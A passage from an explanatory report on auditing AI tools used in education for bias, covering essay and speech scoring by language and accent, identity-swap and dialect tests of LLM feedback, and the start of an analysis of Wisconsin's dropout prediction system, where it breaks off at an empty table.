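Human raters had put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of the Japanese speakers' essays, a difference hidden in these totals, so Gayed compared essays within each band. In all three bands, speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish received higher marks on average than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was 0.21 points among low-band essays, 0.33 among medium-band essays and 0.30 among high-band essays.

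Gaps of that size moved many essays into a different score band. Among essays that human raters placed in the high band, the model marked down 44% of those by East Asian-language writers and 21% of those by European-language writers. Among essays in the low band, it moved up 34% of those by East Asian-language writers and 52% of those by European-language writers. The model therefore looked more accurate for East Asian-language writers than for European-language writers on weak essays, and less accurate on strong ones. Averaged over all essays, these differences nearly canceled out.

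The table lists all 11 languages. The offset is the average distance, in standard deviations, between a language group's marks and the model's average for the same band.

| First language | Essays in the high band, by human mark | Offset in the model's marks | Essays used in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 | 26 |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 | 23 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 | 13 |
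| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 | 52 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 | 9 |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 | 5 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 | 7 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 | 83 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 | 30 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 | 50 |
| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 | 56 |

Gayed checked whether the model had seen too few essays by East Asian writers, but the last column shows that Chinese speakers wrote more of the fine-tuning essays than any other group. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers but had offsets in opposite directions. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between the number of fine-tuning essays and the offset was −0.43, which could easily be chance with so few languages (*p* = 0.18).

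This makes a shortage of examples an unlikely cause, but the training data could still be the cause in other ways. The count does not include the essays' marks, and if most of the 56 Korean speakers' essays had low marks, the model could have learned to associate traces of Korean with weak writing. Gemma had also learned from a huge amount of other text before Gayed fine-tuned it, and the comparison does not cover that text.

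### Two explanations for the TOEFL gap

Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may be biased, reacting more strongly than the ETS scoring guide justifies to features that come from a writer's first language, such as typical errors or ways of organizing an argument. Or the European-language writers' essays may have been better within each band. The high band includes marks of 4, 4.5 and 5, so one group could have mostly 5s and another mostly 4s, and the public data would not show it.

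The published share of essays in each band allows a rough estimate of how large a difference in human marks could remain within the bands. If the human marks in each of the two regions followed a bell curve matching the region's shares of low, medium and high essays, European-language writers would average about half a point higher, and part of that difference would remain within each band. Random error in the human marks adds to it, for the same reason that random error in test scores can make teachers look biased. If random error accounts for a fifth of the variation in human marks within each region, it adds about 0.1 points in every band.

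| Band | Gap in the model's marks | Hidden by the wide bands | From random error in human marks | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

On these assumptions, real differences in quality could explain more than half of the gap in each band, and the rest may be bias. The split would change if the marks don't follow a bell curve, which is only a guess, or if the share of luck is larger or smaller than a fifth.

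The offsets also follow the human results closely, with a correlation of 0.94 between the share of high-band essays and the offset across the languages in the table. Either real differences in quality or a model that used traces of a first language as a stand-in for skill would produce this pattern. The original ETS marks or a second human rating of some of the essays would help to separate the two explanations, but the public data include neither.

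Gayed also describes an earlier test by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and scored 880 essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers from the same collection. Their model gave all four groups higher scores than the human raters did, with the largest gap for German speakers (a standardized mean difference of +0.29). Since models from two different companies raised German speakers' marks, the effect is probably not specific to Gemma. But both tests used the same wide bands, and Liu, Qi and Lu had trained their model on essays by the same four groups. Their result doesn't show which explanation is right.

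### A French exam with almost no gap

A scorer can also pass this kind of audit. Wilkens and colleagues used exam essays from the TCF, a French-language test that people take for purposes such as naturalization in France or immigration to Canada. They trained eight scorers on 27,683 essays. All eight were built on CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT that is much smaller than a chatbot's LLM. They tested the best scorers on another 961 essays, each marked by 9 to 55 people.

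Wilkens and colleagues applied the three measures from Loukina and colleagues and found no bias by gender, task type or the language candidates used most in daily life. The scores were compressed, with the best scorer placing about 56% of essays from the top level, C2, one level too low. But the larger collection was balanced by level and language, which makes compression less likely to look like bias against a language. The 961 essays are stronger evidence because they resembled a real exam session and still showed no bias.

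Some small gaps appeared among the 791 essays on which two raters had disagreed by two levels. For one scorer, everyday language explained 20% of the variation in the size of the errors. But each of the ten test runs would have included only about 79 of these essays, and sorting 79 essays into eight language groups explains about 9% of the variation on average by chance alone. The correct mark is also in doubt when two experts place an essay two levels apart.

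The group comparisons also missed people whom the scorers marked unfairly. In one essay, the writer spelled French by ear, with "mont sanc" for *mon sac* ("my bag"). In another, *è* replaced *e* throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard problem or poor eyesight. The scorers relied heavily on spelling errors and gave A1, the lowest level, to texts that human raters had placed two levels higher for their fluency and sentence structure. People who learned French mainly by speaking it, or who have a disability that affects their spelling, may lose marks this way. An audit by gender and language would not show this, because candidates' records might not include how they learned French or whether they have trouble spelling.

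### A small audit in Chile

Many universities that want to audit a marking tool will have data from only one course. *Algorithmic Fairness Audit of an AI Tool for Student Assessment* (Carú and Calderón, 2026) examined a course with 55 engineering students in Chile. The university ran Mixtral, an open LLM from the French company Mistral, after fine-tuning it on 1,240 assignments that instructors had marked. On a scale from 1 to 7, women averaged 5.82 and men 6.61.

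Correcting for multiple comparisons raised the reported *p*-value for this gap from 0.032 to 0.096, and none of the three main comparisons remained significant. One of them, on how well feedback matched the marking criteria, included only six Indigenous students.

The statistics for the gender gap also contradict each other. Carú and Calderón give an effect size of 0.48 standard deviations, but their averages and standard deviations imply about 0.91. The same figures imply a *p*-value of about 0.002, which would have remained significant after the correction. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, so the strength of the evidence is unclear.

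Even a correct and significant gap would not show that the tool was biased, because the men may have handed in better work. Two instructors marked 124 assignments without seeing the AI's grades, and their marks correlated with the tool's at 0.86. But Carú and Calderón do not compare the human and machine marks separately for women and men, as the design needs. They suspect that the tool learned to prefer a terse, technical style, since 78% of the high-scoring answers in its training data were written that way. One student felt that "more narrative" explanations with local examples had counted against them. The suspicion is reasonable, and the university could easily test it by having the two instructors mark all 55 assignments without seeing names, then comparing the gap between men's and women's marks with the gap in the tool's marks.

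### Accents in speech scoring

In a speaking test, a model's score can depend on how the speaker sounds as well as on the words. Schlosser (2026) reports in *Accent bias* that researchers at the University of Washington had people with different accents read the same script and asked models from Google and OpenAI to score them. The models scored American and British speakers higher than Chinese and Nigerian speakers. Because everyone read the same text, better answers cannot explain the difference.

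Whether the difference is unfair depends on the purpose of the score. An interviewer who wants to know what a candidate thinks has no reason to score the same words differently. A language examiner may legitimately mark pronunciation, so some difference could be correct for speakers who are hard to understand. This justification is weaker for Nigerian speakers, many of whom have spoken English since childhood. To test whether it holds, an auditor would need human ratings of how easily listeners understood each recording.

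Machines can have trouble with accents that people understand. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents*, a study of people who speak English as a second language, found that the accuracy of Siri and Google Assistant varied with a speaker's first language. Human raters showed no such bias. The samples were small, with 12 and 60 speakers, and neither assistant is an exam scorer. But some scoring systems turn speech into text before they mark it, so they will also mark any errors the transcription introduces.

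A model that receives video as well as audio may react to a speaker's face. Kim, Yoo and colleagues, in *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, paired the same recordings of native speakers with pictures of different people. In English, most of the commercial models they tested reported a non-native accent when the face was Asian. The pattern was different in Korean. An exam provider can avoid this by giving the scorer only the audio.

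The audio can carry irrelevant signals too. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026, *Louder, Longer, Livelier*) changed the volume, content and emotional tone of recordings and had six speech models judge the results. The models consistently preferred louder audio. A student whose family can only afford a cheap microphone could therefore lose marks for a reason unrelated to how well they speak. The models' written explanations rarely mentioned the change in sound that had altered their judgment, so a teacher who read them would probably not notice the problem. The effects were also easier to see when a model compared two recordings than when it scored each one separately, so an auditor who looks only at separate scores may miss them.

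How much a speaker's accent affects an audio model's answers depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) measured how far models' answers to real recordings shifted with the speaker's accent. On a set of recordings by 24 speakers, the average shift was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed a candidate. The models ranked similarly from most to least biased on two separate collections of recordings, with a correlation of 0.76. A school could therefore use published results to avoid the most biased models, but it would still need to test its chosen model on its own task.

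### Model, task and human standard

GPT-4o marked American school essays almost a point too low, but AI scoring does not typically err in that direction. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research in which AI tools usually gave higher marks than human markers. In an earlier study of GPT-3.5 that The Hechinger Report describes, marks were too high about as often as too low. The group that benefits can also change, since e-rater favored East Asian test-takers but Gemma gave them lower marks than it gave European-language writers.

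A model's marks can also change over time. Gayed cites work by Pack and colleagues (2024) in which the correlation between LLM and human marks on English learners' essays fell between two test dates. A company can update a model without changing its name, so an audit from last year may not describe the system a teacher uses today. Marks also depend on the instructions a model receives. Johnson and Zhang gave GPT-4o no sample essays, and a few marked examples might have reduced or removed the gap they found.

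The same automated scorer can look worse or slightly better than human raters, depending on the human standard used to test it. In the larger French collection, individual raters matched the official level 75% of the time and the best scorer 60%, but the raters had an advantage because their own marks had helped to set that level. On the 961 essays with many markers, which provide a stronger standard, the best scorer matched the official level 67% of the time, and two randomly chosen raters matched it 59% and 65% of the time.

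Human raters and the machine may sometimes have marked different texts. Gayed read the two essays on which Gemma and the ETS raters disagreed most, both by French speakers. The raters had placed them in the low band and the model in the high band. Both read like competent essays but broke off mid-sentence. The raters may have seen longer versions or penalized the essays for being unfinished, and it is unclear from the surviving text which happened.

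A school or university that wants to rely on an AI marker therefore needs human marks for its own students' essays, preferably from several people who do not see the students' names. The number of essays depends on the size of the gap it wants to detect. If the differences between machine and human marks have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, it needs around 250 essays from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 points, which is about the size of the gap for Asian American students. A large testing organization can easily collect that many, but a university with a course of 55 students would have to combine several years or several courses that use the same model and marking criteria.

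## Testing whether a student's identity changes the output

Gayed could not tell whether Gemma was biased against Korean speakers or whether their essays were weaker. An identity-swap test avoids this problem by keeping the essay the same and changing only its stated author. Researchers also use this test on scientific papers.

### How the test works

The auditor sends each essay to the model once with a cue such as "The student is female" and once with another cue, then averages the differences between the two marks.

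Suppose an essay would get a mark of *q* without any cue, and the two cues add *a* and *b*. The marks are then *q* + *a* and *q* + *b*, plus random variation from run to run. Their difference is *a* − *b* plus random variation, so the essay's quality cancels out.

Marking the same essays under both identity cues makes the test more sensitive. Suppose essays differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and repeated marks for the same essay vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. An auditor who marks 600 essays under both cues has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.08 points. With 600 essays under one cue and 600 different essays under the other, the number of marks is the same, but the gap would have to be about 0.18 points for the same chance of detection. Sending some prompts twice unchanged shows how large a difference noise alone can produce.

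The same subtraction also cancels any penalty for the writing itself. A model that takes five points off every essay written in a dialect can therefore pass an identity-swap test on race and still undermark many Black students.

### What a name signals

Many tests use a name instead of a label, because a teacher is more likely to paste in an essay headed "Lakisha" than to state the student's race. But a name can suggest social class, religion or immigration as well as race. Suppose a model gives the same essay these average marks:

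| | Name suggests a poor family | Name suggests an affluent family |
|---|---|---|
| Black student | 68 | 70 |
| White student | 69 | 71 |

Race makes a difference of one point here, and class makes a difference of two. An auditor who compared only two names that differ in both race and class would find a gap of three points and might attribute all of it to race. Using names associated with each class for every race separates the two effects.

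In India, a surname can indicate caste. DW describes an AI tool that, while correcting an application, replaced the applicant's surname with one that signaled a higher caste. An audit of marks alone would miss this kind of treatment.

### Feedback on 600 school essays

LLMs mostly write comments to students, which are harder to compare than marks. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) compared the words in feedback on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and the rest argued that a face-like landform on Mars was natural.

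The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Newer models have since replaced all four. The baseline prompt told the model to act as a middle school English teacher and write comments that would "best address the student's needs". A "marked" prompt added a sentence about the student, for example that the student was Black, unmotivated or an English language learner. For most attributes, a "comparative" prompt named the contrasting group, such as white or motivated students. For English language learners and students with a learning disability, the baseline served as the comparison.

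Tan and colleagues calculated a log-odds ratio for each word to find the words that distinguish two collections of feedback. Suppose "powerful" appears 60 times in one collection and 30 times in another of the same length. The method adds imaginary occurrences to both counts so that rare words don't produce extreme results. If it adds ten to each, the log-odds ratio is about ln(70/40) = 0.56. Dividing by its standard error, √(1/70 + 1/40) = 0.20, gives a *z*-score of 2.8, which is above the usual cutoff of 1.96.

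For each attribute, the researchers kept the 20 most distinctive words that were significant for more than one model. They then measured what share of the words in the feedback came from that list, leaving out function words and words about the essay topic.

| Label in the prompt | Some of its distinctive words | Share without a label | Change with the label, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
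| Low achievement | spelling, grammar, unclear | 10.6% | +2.4 |
| English language learner | verb, tense, mistake | 4.9% | +3.8 |
| Learning disability | shorter, easier, great | 3.3% | +3.3 |
| Black | powerful, excellent, systemic | 1.0% | +1.9 |
| Hispanic | English, vocabulary, family | 1.7% | +2.0 |
| Asian | respect, academic, polished | 2.4% | +1.4 |
| Female | love, empathy, feel | 6.1% | +0.6 |
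| Unmotivated | let's, great, interesting | 5.8% | +4.3 |

Feedback to students labeled Black contained more praise and more encouragement to write about personal experience, and it used the words "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often than feedback to students labeled white. Students labeled Hispanic received more comments on their English, similar to the comments English language learners received. GPT-4o wrote to one student labeled Asian that capitalizing "I" would show self-respect, and GPT-3.5 wrote to a student labeled female about "girls like us". Students labeled male, white or high-achieving received more comments on their reasoning and how to develop it.

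Tan and colleagues conclude that feedback for Black, Hispanic and Asian students assumed limited ability in English. Their word list doesn't support this well for Black students, whose feedback used "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" less often than white students' feedback did. The evidence suggests instead that criticism was withheld from Black students, including criticism of their spelling.

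The changes in the table also partly result from how the researchers chose the words. They chose each list because its words differed between these prompts, then measured the difference in the same feedback, so the percentages describe the size of the shift but do not independently confirm it. A fairer check would choose the words using half of the essays and measure the difference in the other half.

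The lists also depended on the assignment. When Tan and colleagues analyzed the two writing tasks separately, the tasks shared 63 to 72% of the top words for needs and motivation, but only 24 to 38% of those for race and gender. Some of the words that differed were near-synonyms, but the racial pattern still may not be exactly the same in other assignments, such as history essays.

Any racial label prompted some language about identity. Labeling the student white raised the share of words from the "Black" list by 0.35 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points for the Black label. The gap between the two labels was therefore about 1.5 points.

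Names had smaller and less consistent effects. Black names increased the use of words on the "Black" list, and names that were not white or not male slightly increased the use of words associated with learning disabilities and low motivation, but the results were noisy. A teacher who pastes in an essay with a name on it can therefore expect less distortion than the table shows. The larger effects matter more for feedback tools connected to a school's records, which can pass on a student's demographics, past achievement and learning needs without the teacher typing them in.

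### Gender in the essay and in the prompt

Students also reveal things about themselves in what they write. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) tested both these cues and explicit descriptions of the student, using 600 school essays and six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one experiment, they changed gendered words in the essay, such as "he" to "she" or "woman" to "man". In the other, they left the essay unchanged and described its author as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed one.

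The study measured the distance between embeddings of the feedback for the two versions. Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback in all six models, by 0.26 to 0.29 standard deviations, while changing female words to male ones had no significant effect on this measure. Naming the author's gender made a difference in three models, where the effect of John versus Emily was 0.20 standard deviations in GPT-5 mini, 0.62 in GPT-4o mini and 1.19 in Llama 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no effect.

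A distance measure can show that feedback changed, but not whether it got worse. In a sample from GPT-4o mini, Emily received more exclamations and more direct instructions, such as to avoid complex sentences, while John received slightly more optional suggestions (28 per 100 words, compared with 27.1 for Emily). Alex received the fewest suggestions, at 25.5, so the results don't fit a simple pattern of the model treating boys normally and girls worse.

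The word swaps can also damage the essay. One task was about the Seagoing Cowboys, and the swap turned them into "Seagoing Cowgirls", which a teacher might reasonably question. John and Emily also differed in more than gender, since a single-sex school may suggest a wealthier family.

The distance measure raises doubts. For GPT-5 mini, two rounds of feedback on the same unaltered essays were 0.161 apart on average, and so was feedback from the shuffled groups used for comparison. As Du and colleagues describe it, the shuffling mostly pairs feedback on different essays. Feedback on the same essay should be closer together than feedback on different essays, so their effect sizes are hard to interpret. The results for named authors are more useful because they at least show that models differ and that a school could choose one that reacts less.

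### Guessing identity from the writing

A model might also infer a student's demographic traits from an essay without a name or label. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 5,592 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. In separate sessions, they asked it to infer the writer's gender, infer whether the writer was a native English speaker, and score the essay from 1 to 6. It could answer "uncertain" to the questions about gender and native language.

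GPT-4o gave a definite answer about gender for only 8% of the essays, and about 92% of those answers were right. Some of these essays may have mentioned the writer's gender. The model gave a definite answer about first language for almost every essay and was right about 82% of the time. But 90% of the writers were native speakers, and always answering "native" would have been more accurate on five of the six essay topics. The exception was distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. GPT-4o was right about 86% of the time on that topic, compared with 75% for always answering "native".

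The scoring results depended on whether GPT-4o had guessed the writer's first language correctly. Yang and colleagues' regression implies these average errors, in points on the six-point scale:

| | First language identified correctly | Not identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.71 | 0.37 |

In Yang and colleagues' study, scoring errors were largest for non-native writers whom GPT-4o had recognized as non-native. The study does not establish that the model recognizes these students and then marks them down. It does not state whether a positive error means a mark that is too high or too low. GPT-4o also guessed the writers' status in a separate session, and the scoring session had no access to that guess.

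Grouping essays by whether GPT-4o correctly guessed if the writer was a native speaker also groups them by how they are written. The non-native writers it recognized probably had the most visible traces of another language, and the native speakers it recognized probably wrote the most fluent English. The writers it got wrong were native speakers whose writing seemed foreign and non-native speakers whose writing did not. A scorer that responded only to errors in the text, without inferring anything about the writer, would also treat native and non-native speakers more differently when GPT-4o's guesses were right than when they were wrong.

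An identity swap could distinguish between these explanations. The auditor would submit each essay to the scorer twice, once stating that the writer is a native speaker and once stating that the writer is not. If the marks stay the same, the larger errors probably come from the writing. Yang and colleagues found little sign of gender bias. They also cite a study by Yancey and colleagues in which GPT-4's scoring of short essays did not vary significantly by gender or first language, so the pattern may not hold for other tasks.

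### Dialect

Swapping the dialect of a text instead of the student's identity label tests for a penalty that label swaps miss. This method adapts the "matched guise" experiments of the 1960s, in which people heard the same speaker say the same thing in different accents and then rated the speaker's character. The researcher gives an LLM a sentence in one of two dialects and measures the probability it assigns to various adjectives describing the writer. If "reliable" has a probability of 2% after the standard version and 1% after the dialect version, the log ratio of the dialect probability to the standard one is ln(1/2) = −0.69.

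Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* describes a *Nature* paper by Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King that used this method on models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models associated African American English with words such as "dirty", "stupid" and "lazy", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. Their descriptions were much more positive when the researchers asked about African Americans directly. A test that states a student's race may therefore miss a model's bias against the way that student writes.

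Comparing African American English with standard American English doesn't show whether a model is reacting to race or to the dialect's low prestige. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which come from the same country but differ in prestige. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that they wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties. They collected over half a million scores for adjectives such as "trustworthy" and "shady" from ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

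The study found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes, but it concerned housing, with the models judging the writer as a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah says that ordinary tests of a model's output will not catch this bias because it lies in the probabilities of words. Measuring those probabilities is therefore a more sensitive test, but a bias it detects need not change any decision. If the probability of "reliable" falls from 2% to 1% and the model would have chosen another word either way, the student may never notice a difference.

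The way a teacher asks an LLM for a judgment could make its bias stronger. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate people based on their tweets, shown either alone or next to a tweet in another dialect, and reports more bias when the tweets were shown together. Asking an LLM which of two essays is better may therefore be riskier than asking it to mark each one separately.

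*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026) found that six LLMs favored continuations in standard American English even when the preceding text was in African American English. A tutoring or writing assistant that behaved this way could replace dialect that a student had used deliberately in a story or dialogue. This could affect many people, since over 80% of the world's 1.6 billion English speakers do not use standard American English (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026, *DialectLLM*).

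The cause probably lies in several stages of training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research finding that African American English made up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. Developers then train LLMs with reward models, which score possible answers and often give lower scores to text in the dialect.

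Kalluri thinks policymakers should consider banning LLMs from academic assessment. These experiments alone are weak evidence for a ban, because judging a stranger's character from a sentence is a different task from applying a marking guide to an essay. A closer test would translate whole essays into a dialect and compare the marks for each criterion. A lower grammar mark could be fair if the guide requires standard grammar, but if the mark for the quality of the argument also fell, the model would be penalizing the dialect itself.

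### Religion and family income

In 2021, Abid, Farooqi and Zou tested GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, for religious bias by having it complete a sentence about two Muslims walking into an unnamed place. Of 100 completions, 66 involved violence, far more than for other religious groups. GPT-3 lacked the later training that makes chatbots avoid such answers, so this result is a poor guide to the models students use today. More recent research has found other religious biases, including a preference for Catholicism, reported by Religion News Service in 2026.

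None of the studies of students described here varied religion, which was not among Tan and colleagues' eight attributes or the counseling study's 14 labels. They therefore provide no evidence on whether an LLM gives a Muslim student lower marks or different advice. An auditor could easily test this by taking essays on community service and changing only whether the writer volunteers at a church, a mosque, a synagogue or a secular youth club. Given the results on dialect, an indirect cue like this would be more informative than the sentence "The student is Muslim."

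There is more evidence on income. In the counseling study, the label "low-income" produced some of the clearest differences, although they shrank when the description included grades and attendance. Tan and colleagues also cite work by Weissburg and colleagues (2024) in which LLMs chose stereotyped learning content based on attributes including income. On marking, Yang and colleagues describe research by Litman and colleagues in which three automated essay scorers had different biases by gender, race and socioeconomic status. That study compared groups of real students, so it shows unequal errors but not that a sign of poverty caused them.

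Students' writing may also signal their background less clearly to an LLM than a label does. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) gave four LLMs unfinished texts from Reddit and YouTube by people of different socioeconomic status. The models adapted their style only slightly, sometimes by caricature, and were better at imitating people of higher status. The study did not involve marking, but it suggests that a tool that rewrites students' drafts may make them sound like the writing of better-off people.

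### Personalization or lowered expectations

Teachers routinely adapt their comments to the student, and a model that ignored a learning disability would teach poorly. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that adapting to a student may be better than "blindness" to the student's needs, and they cite surveys in which teachers want AI tools that respond to students' identities. Their prompt also asked for feedback that addressed the student's needs and then supplied a race or gender, which suggested that this information was relevant.

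Race is still a poor reason to change comments on an essay the model has already read. If the essay lacks evidence but only a white student's feedback mentions it, a Black student who submits the same essay has less chance to improve, and praise doesn't make up for that. Tan and colleagues point to research in which human teachers also gave minority students more praise and less criticism, so the models may have learned this pattern from people. A teacher could reasonably use cultural background to choose an example that a particular student will recognize, but only if they know something about that student. Suggesting family responsibilities to a student because of the label "Hispanic" is a guess based on a stereotype.

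Labels for learning needs are harder to judge, because they can give a teacher useful information that the essay does not. A verb error may be a typo for one student, while another may not know the rule and would benefit from an explanation. Shorter comments may be easier for a student with a learning disability to use, but telling that student to write shorter sentences changes the student's goal as well as how the teacher explains it.

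The most important check is whether the extra help replaces other help. Suppose an essay normally gets four comments on its argument and four on its language. If adding the label "English language learner" produces four more language comments, the share about the argument falls from a half to a third, but the student still gets all four argument comments. If the label instead leads to two argument comments being replaced with language comments, the share falls to a quarter and the student loses half of the advice on reasoning. Tan and colleagues measure how common words are relative to other words, so the measure for words about argument would fall in both cases. They write that attention to language came at the expense of ideas and reasoning, but confirming this would require counting the comments each student received.

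Even a real reduction in feedback may be justified for a while, since a student with eight corrections to make may do better with three. A school could test this by randomly assigning English language learners to receive adapted or standard feedback. Teachers who don't know which version each student received would then mark the revised essays and a later essay written without help. If the adapted feedback improves grammar but leaves students further behind in argument after a term, it is setting a lower standard for them.

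## Predicting dropout, awarding grades and selecting applicants

Dropout models, the formula that set England's exam grades in 2020 and software that ranks applicants all assess a student partly on other people's outcomes. Schools and universities then act on these estimates. An auditor therefore has to check how accurate the estimates are for each group and whether acting on them helps students. Wisconsin's dropout scores show that accuracy can be a poor guide to whether students benefit.

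### How Wisconsin scored its students

In 2022, 94% of white students in Wisconsin's public schools graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic students and 71% of Black students. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), the state's education department asked in 2011 for $20 million to send resources directly to struggling districts. The governor instead cut school funding by nearly $800 million, eliminating the grant program. The department turned to software and began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012.

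The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page lists the model's main inputs, all from the previous school year: attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, and state test scores. The model also used the student's school and a "combination of student demographic attributes". *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports over 40 inputs, including race, gender and family income. The department's guide for schools did not mention that the inputs included race, gender and eligibility for cheaper school lunches.

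Each year the department trained a new model for each grade, combining several methods based on decision trees. It trained each model on the five most recent groups of students whose outcomes it knew. Because eighth graders take at least four more years to graduate, the eighth-grade model used in 2020–21 was trained on students who were in that grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16.

The model scored each student's chance of graduating on time from 0 to 100, with a margin of error of about 3 points for most students. Students got a high-risk label if their score plus the margin was below 78.5, a low-risk label if their score minus the margin was above 78.5, and a moderate-risk label otherwise. A student with an estimated 75% chance of graduating on time and a 3-point margin therefore counted as high-risk.

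The state thus deliberately accepted many false alarms. Under the cost rule described earlier, this threshold makes sense if missing a future dropout is about three times as bad as giving someone a needless label. Perdomo and colleagues report that the department chose it for a more practical reason, to get a suitable number of students in each category. About 11% of students got the high-risk label each year and 6% the moderate one.

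*Of Needles and Haystacks*, a paper by the system's designer, Jared Knowles, calls the predictions highly accurate. The Markup found that when the system predicted that a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time. Both descriptions are defensible. Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 eighth graders and found that nearly 97% of those labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labeled high risk. Most high-risk labels were wrong, but students with that label were still about ten times as likely as low-risk students to fail to graduate on time. The area under the ROC curve was 0.80, below the 0.86 that Knowles had estimated.

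### Two racial errors that pull in opposite directions

When the department examined the system's fairness in 2021, it found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students.

"False alarm rate" could mean the false positive rate (here, the share of graduates with a high-risk label) or the share of high-risk labels that turned out to be wrong. Which group has the higher rate, and by how much, can depend on the measure used. The table applies the real graduation rates from 2022 to 1,000 students in each group, but the numbers of labels are invented.

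| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 940 | 710 |
| Got a high-risk label | 60 | 500 |
| Got the label but graduated | 48 | 300 |
| Share of graduates with the label | 5% | 42% |
| Share of labels that were wrong | 80% | 60% |

This model has a much higher false positive rate for Black students than for other students, but a smaller share of its warnings about Black students are wrong.

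The outcomes at each score suggest that the state's figure is almost certainly the false positive rate. Perdomo and colleagues found that among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white students had scores of around 35, while non-white students had scores closer to 60. The same pattern held across the whole range, so at any given score, non-white students graduated less often than white students. A high-risk label was therefore probably right more often for non-white students, which is hard to reconcile with the share of high-risk labels that were wrong being 42 points higher for Black students. The inference isn't conclusive, because the "non-white" group also includes Asian students and others.

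The outcomes also show that DEWS was miscalibrated by race. It underestimated everyone's chance of graduating, especially white students'. If a school helped the students with the lowest scores first, a white student would get help before a non-white student who was equally likely to drop out. Perdomo and colleagues found the same problem for students with disabilities and students from low-income families.

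So Black students who would graduate were more likely to get a discouraging label, and non-white students who needed help were ranked too low on the list. Correcting one of these errors can worsen the other. If the state recalibrated the scores and kept the list at the same length, it would include more non-white students, including more who would have graduated anyway. The impossibility result implies that even perfectly calibrated scores would normally produce more false alarms in the group with the higher dropout rate. Gándara and colleagues also found more false alarms for Black and Hispanic students in models that predict college graduation.

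A smaller study found a similar gap by nationality. *Predicting Early Dropout* (Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues, 2021) used only information available at enrollment to predict which computer engineering students at a European university would leave. Foreign students left more often (58%, against 41% of nationals), and among students who stayed, the calibrated model gave foreigners a higher average risk of leaving. But the size of this gap is very uncertain because the test covered only 258 students. If they had the same mix as the full dataset, about 31 were foreign, and only about 13 of those stayed.

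### What schools did with the scores

In Wisconsin, a false alarm could harm a student or not, depending on how the school used the score. The department recommended that schools start with the high-risk students but did not require it. One superintendent told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received.

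In Racine, middle schools once used the scores to choose students for a program that included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. A child placed in such a program unnecessarily could miss ordinary lessons and lose friends. Students who spoke to The Markup found the high-risk label itself stigmatizing.

It is also unclear how many schools used the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues found that about two thirds of districts logged in to the system at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, but a district that downloads a list once a year may never do anything with it. Of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's informal survey, 38% said they used the predictions.

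To estimate whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. A student whose score plus margin is 78.4 gets a high-risk label, and one at 78.6 gets a moderate-risk label, although the two are practically alike. If the label brings useful help, graduation rates should jump at the cutoff. The researchers took students within one point of the cutoff, fitted a line to the outcomes on each side, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

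| Change in label | Students near the cutoff | Change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
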